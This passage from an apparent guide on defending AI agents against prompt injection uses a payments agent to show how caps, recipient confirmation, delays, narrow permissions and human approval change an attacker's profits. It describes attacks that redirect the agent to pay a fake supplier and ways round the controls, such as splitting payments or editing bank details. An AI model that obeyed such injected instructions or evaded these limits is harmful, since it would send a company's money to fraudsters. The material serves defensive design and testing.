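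Meta hasn't published how many tasks agents can no longer do under the rule. The loss depends on which property the agent gives up. An email assistant that reads mail only from known senders can't handle messages from new customers, while one that needs approval before writing to new recipients may lose very little. The rule also doesn't cover some harms. An agent with no private data can still spread false information, and one that reads only trusted sources is exposed if an attacker takes over one of them.

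### Cutting the payments agent's value to an attacker

Before any of these defences were added, 1% of attacks on the payments agent succeeded. In a successful attack, the agent sent $280,000 to a fake supplier and the attacker netted $125,000, so each attempt was worth $1,250 on average.

Suppose the company caps payments to new recipients at $5,600. If the bank still recovers half and the money mules take the same share as before, a successful attack nets the attacker $2,500, and an attempt is worth $25 on average. A manual attempt, which costs $500, is then unprofitable, but an automated one, which costs $5, still makes $20 on average.

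The company could also confirm each new recipient through a separate channel. An employee would phone the supplier on a number from the company's own records or a public directory, never one from the invoice. The next table assumes this check cuts the attacker's chance of success to 0.01%.

| Defence | Chance of success | Net gain | Value of an attempt | Result of $500 attack | Result of $5 attack |
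|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $125,000 | $1,250 | +$750 | +$1,245 |
| Cap only | 1% | $2,500 | $25 | −$475 | +$20 |
| Confirmation only | 0.01% | $125,000 | $12.50 | −$487.50 | +$7.50 |
| Both | 0.01% | $2,500 | $0.25 | −$499.75 | −$4.75 |

Only the two measures together make the automated attack unprofitable. The margin is large today, but the attack would become profitable again if its cost fell from $5 to 25 cents. That would take about 16 months if the whole cost fell at the 9-fold yearly rate used earlier, or about ten months at the 40-fold rate. The attacker would still need an average of 10,000 attempts per success. A single company would probably notice that many, but an attacker could spread them over thousands of companies.

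The cap has to cover all payments to new recipients over a period, since 50 payments of $5,600 add up to the original $280,000. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's own policies as temporally local, or poorly suited to rules about a sequence of actions, and extends CaMeL with a logic for such rules. A running total in the payment system is simpler, and the system can apply the cap however a request reaches it. This follows OpenAI's recommendation to enforce such limits as close as possible to the effect they are meant to prevent.

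### Other ways to change the attacker's sums

**Delays** give staff time to catch a fraud before the money leaves. If the company holds first payments to new recipients for three days and staff catch 80% of frauds in that time, the original $1,250 falls to $250. The delay helps only if someone checks the held payments.

**Reversible payments** have a similar effect. If the agent can use only payment methods that let the bank recover 90% of stolen money instead of half, an attempt is again worth $250. Using both measures may reduce the value of an attempt by less than their separate effects combined, because a fraud that staff miss for three days is probably harder to reverse.

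**Narrow permissions** can remove a way of causing harm altogether. In their study of the OpenClaw agent, Van hamme and colleagues rated the risk that it would wrongly change customers' bookings at 6. Letting it read the database but not write to it lowered the rating to 3. Read-only access also protects against accidents, such as a badly written command that changes every booking instead of one. OpenAI recommends giving an agent credentials that work only for the current task and expire soon afterwards, so that anyone who steals them gains little.

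**Rate limits** make it harder for an attacker to recover what he spent on preparation. With only the cap in place, the automated attacker makes $20 per attempt. If he spent $300 studying the company, he needs 15 attempts to break even. A limit of ten attempts would leave him with a loss, but only if he can't start again under another name. Limiting the agent's actions, for example to one new recipient a day, is therefore safer than limiting messages from each sender.

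**Variation between deployments** reduces the number of customers that one attack can reach. In the earlier example, an attack that cost $40,000 to develop made a profit of $9,600 across 10,000 firms. Suppose the provider divides those firms among 20 versions of the agent, and an attack developed for one version has to be adapted to each of the other 19. The attacker then loses money if each adaptation costs more than about $505. A model may be able to adapt the attack for much less, so a provider should test how much adaptation costs before relying on variation.

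**Decoys** waste an attacker's effort. With the cap in place, an attempt that costs $5 is worth $25 to the attacker, so attacks would become unprofitable only with more than four decoys for every real agent. Few companies could run that many convincing decoys. A single decoy inbox is still useful as an alarm, because no real supplier has a reason to write to it. A forged invoice that arrives there also shows staff what to look for in the real inbox.

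Most of these measures work less well against a saboteur, but the cap and the narrow permissions still limit the damage he can do.

### How to check that a guarantee is real

The most direct way to test the guarantee is to assume that the attack on the model has succeeded. Testers take the agent's place, send any commands they like to its tools, and try to cause the forbidden harm. If they can pay an unapproved recipient, the guarantee is false, however well the model resists injections. The test follows from David C's advice to treat a prompt injection as if it gave the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

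The testers should know how the defence works and look for every way to cause the same harm. For the payments agent, they might edit an approved supplier's bank details, split a payment to stay under the cap, or ask another agent to make it. Defences that only lower the success rate of attacks should instead be tested by adaptive attackers who make many attempts against the complete system. The test report should give the attackers' budget, the number of attempts and what the attackers knew.

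A buyer can also ask what happened when the testers switched the defence off, because an attack that fails with the defence both on and off shows nothing about the defence. Zingrillo and colleagues did this for each part of COBRA. With the relevant part disabled, between 55% and 100% of the attacks in each group succeeded, so the attacks could work and that part was stopping them.

The organisation should ask the supplier for:

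- the exact wording of the guarantee and its assumptions
- the worst thing the agent can complete before anyone outside it has to make another decision
- the place where each limit operates, and who can change it
- records of blocked attempts, which may show an attacker refining an attack
- proof that staff can both stop the agent and cancel its credentials, since doing one doesn't do the other
- a new test whenever the agent gains a tool or an existing tool changes

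David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Microsoft's title comes close to such a claim. FIDES can stop a successful injection from causing certain harms, but it doesn't stop injections from influencing the model. OpenAI says a second AI model can usefully flag doubtful actions, but that such advisory checks should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

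Human approval is the easiest guarantee to get wrong. If an employee has to approve 200 routine payments a day, he will probably stop reading the requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through such requests create an illusion of oversight, and Microsoft says constant requests for approval make people less vigilant.

A company can measure how often employees approve fraudulent requests by slipping fake ones in among the real ones. The payments agent's confirmation step cuts an attack's chance of success from 1% to 0.01% only if it catches 99% of frauds. If employees approve 30% of the fakes, the chance is 0.3%. With the cap, an attempt is then worth $7.50 on average, so an attack that costs $5 is profitable again.

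Approval works better when requests are rare and the employee can check them against something the attacker doesn't control. The request should show the recipient, the amount and where the account number came from. A summary written by the agent isn't enough, because an attacker who controls the agent can also control its summary.

### When to withhold a permission

Leaving out a permission is often the cheapest guarantee. Suppose the company adds 20 new suppliers a month, and the agent would save ten minutes on each by setting up the payment details itself. At $45 an hour, that saves $150 a month. One $5,600 fraud every 18 months would cost more than that, even if the bank recovered half the money. Unless the company is confident that frauds will be rarer, it should have the agent prepare the details and an employee enter them. The agent can still pay existing suppliers on its own.

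If an agent is useless without a dangerous permission, the organisation can look for a limit outside the agent. At a waterworks, a separate controller could reject any chemical dose outside a safe range, whatever the agent requests. A fixed range may not be enough if the safe dose depends on readings that an attacker can falsify. In that case, the agent should only recommend doses, and staff should check them against independent measurements.

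An organisation should not deploy an agent if a single successful attack would be irreversible or ruinous, the job requires the agent to act on whatever outsiders write, and no outside limit can block harmful actions without also blocking legitimate ones. One example is an agent that releases patients' full medical records to anyone who sends a convincing email. David C reaches the same conclusion more generally, saying that a system that can't tolerate the risk left after these precautions may not be a good use for a language model.
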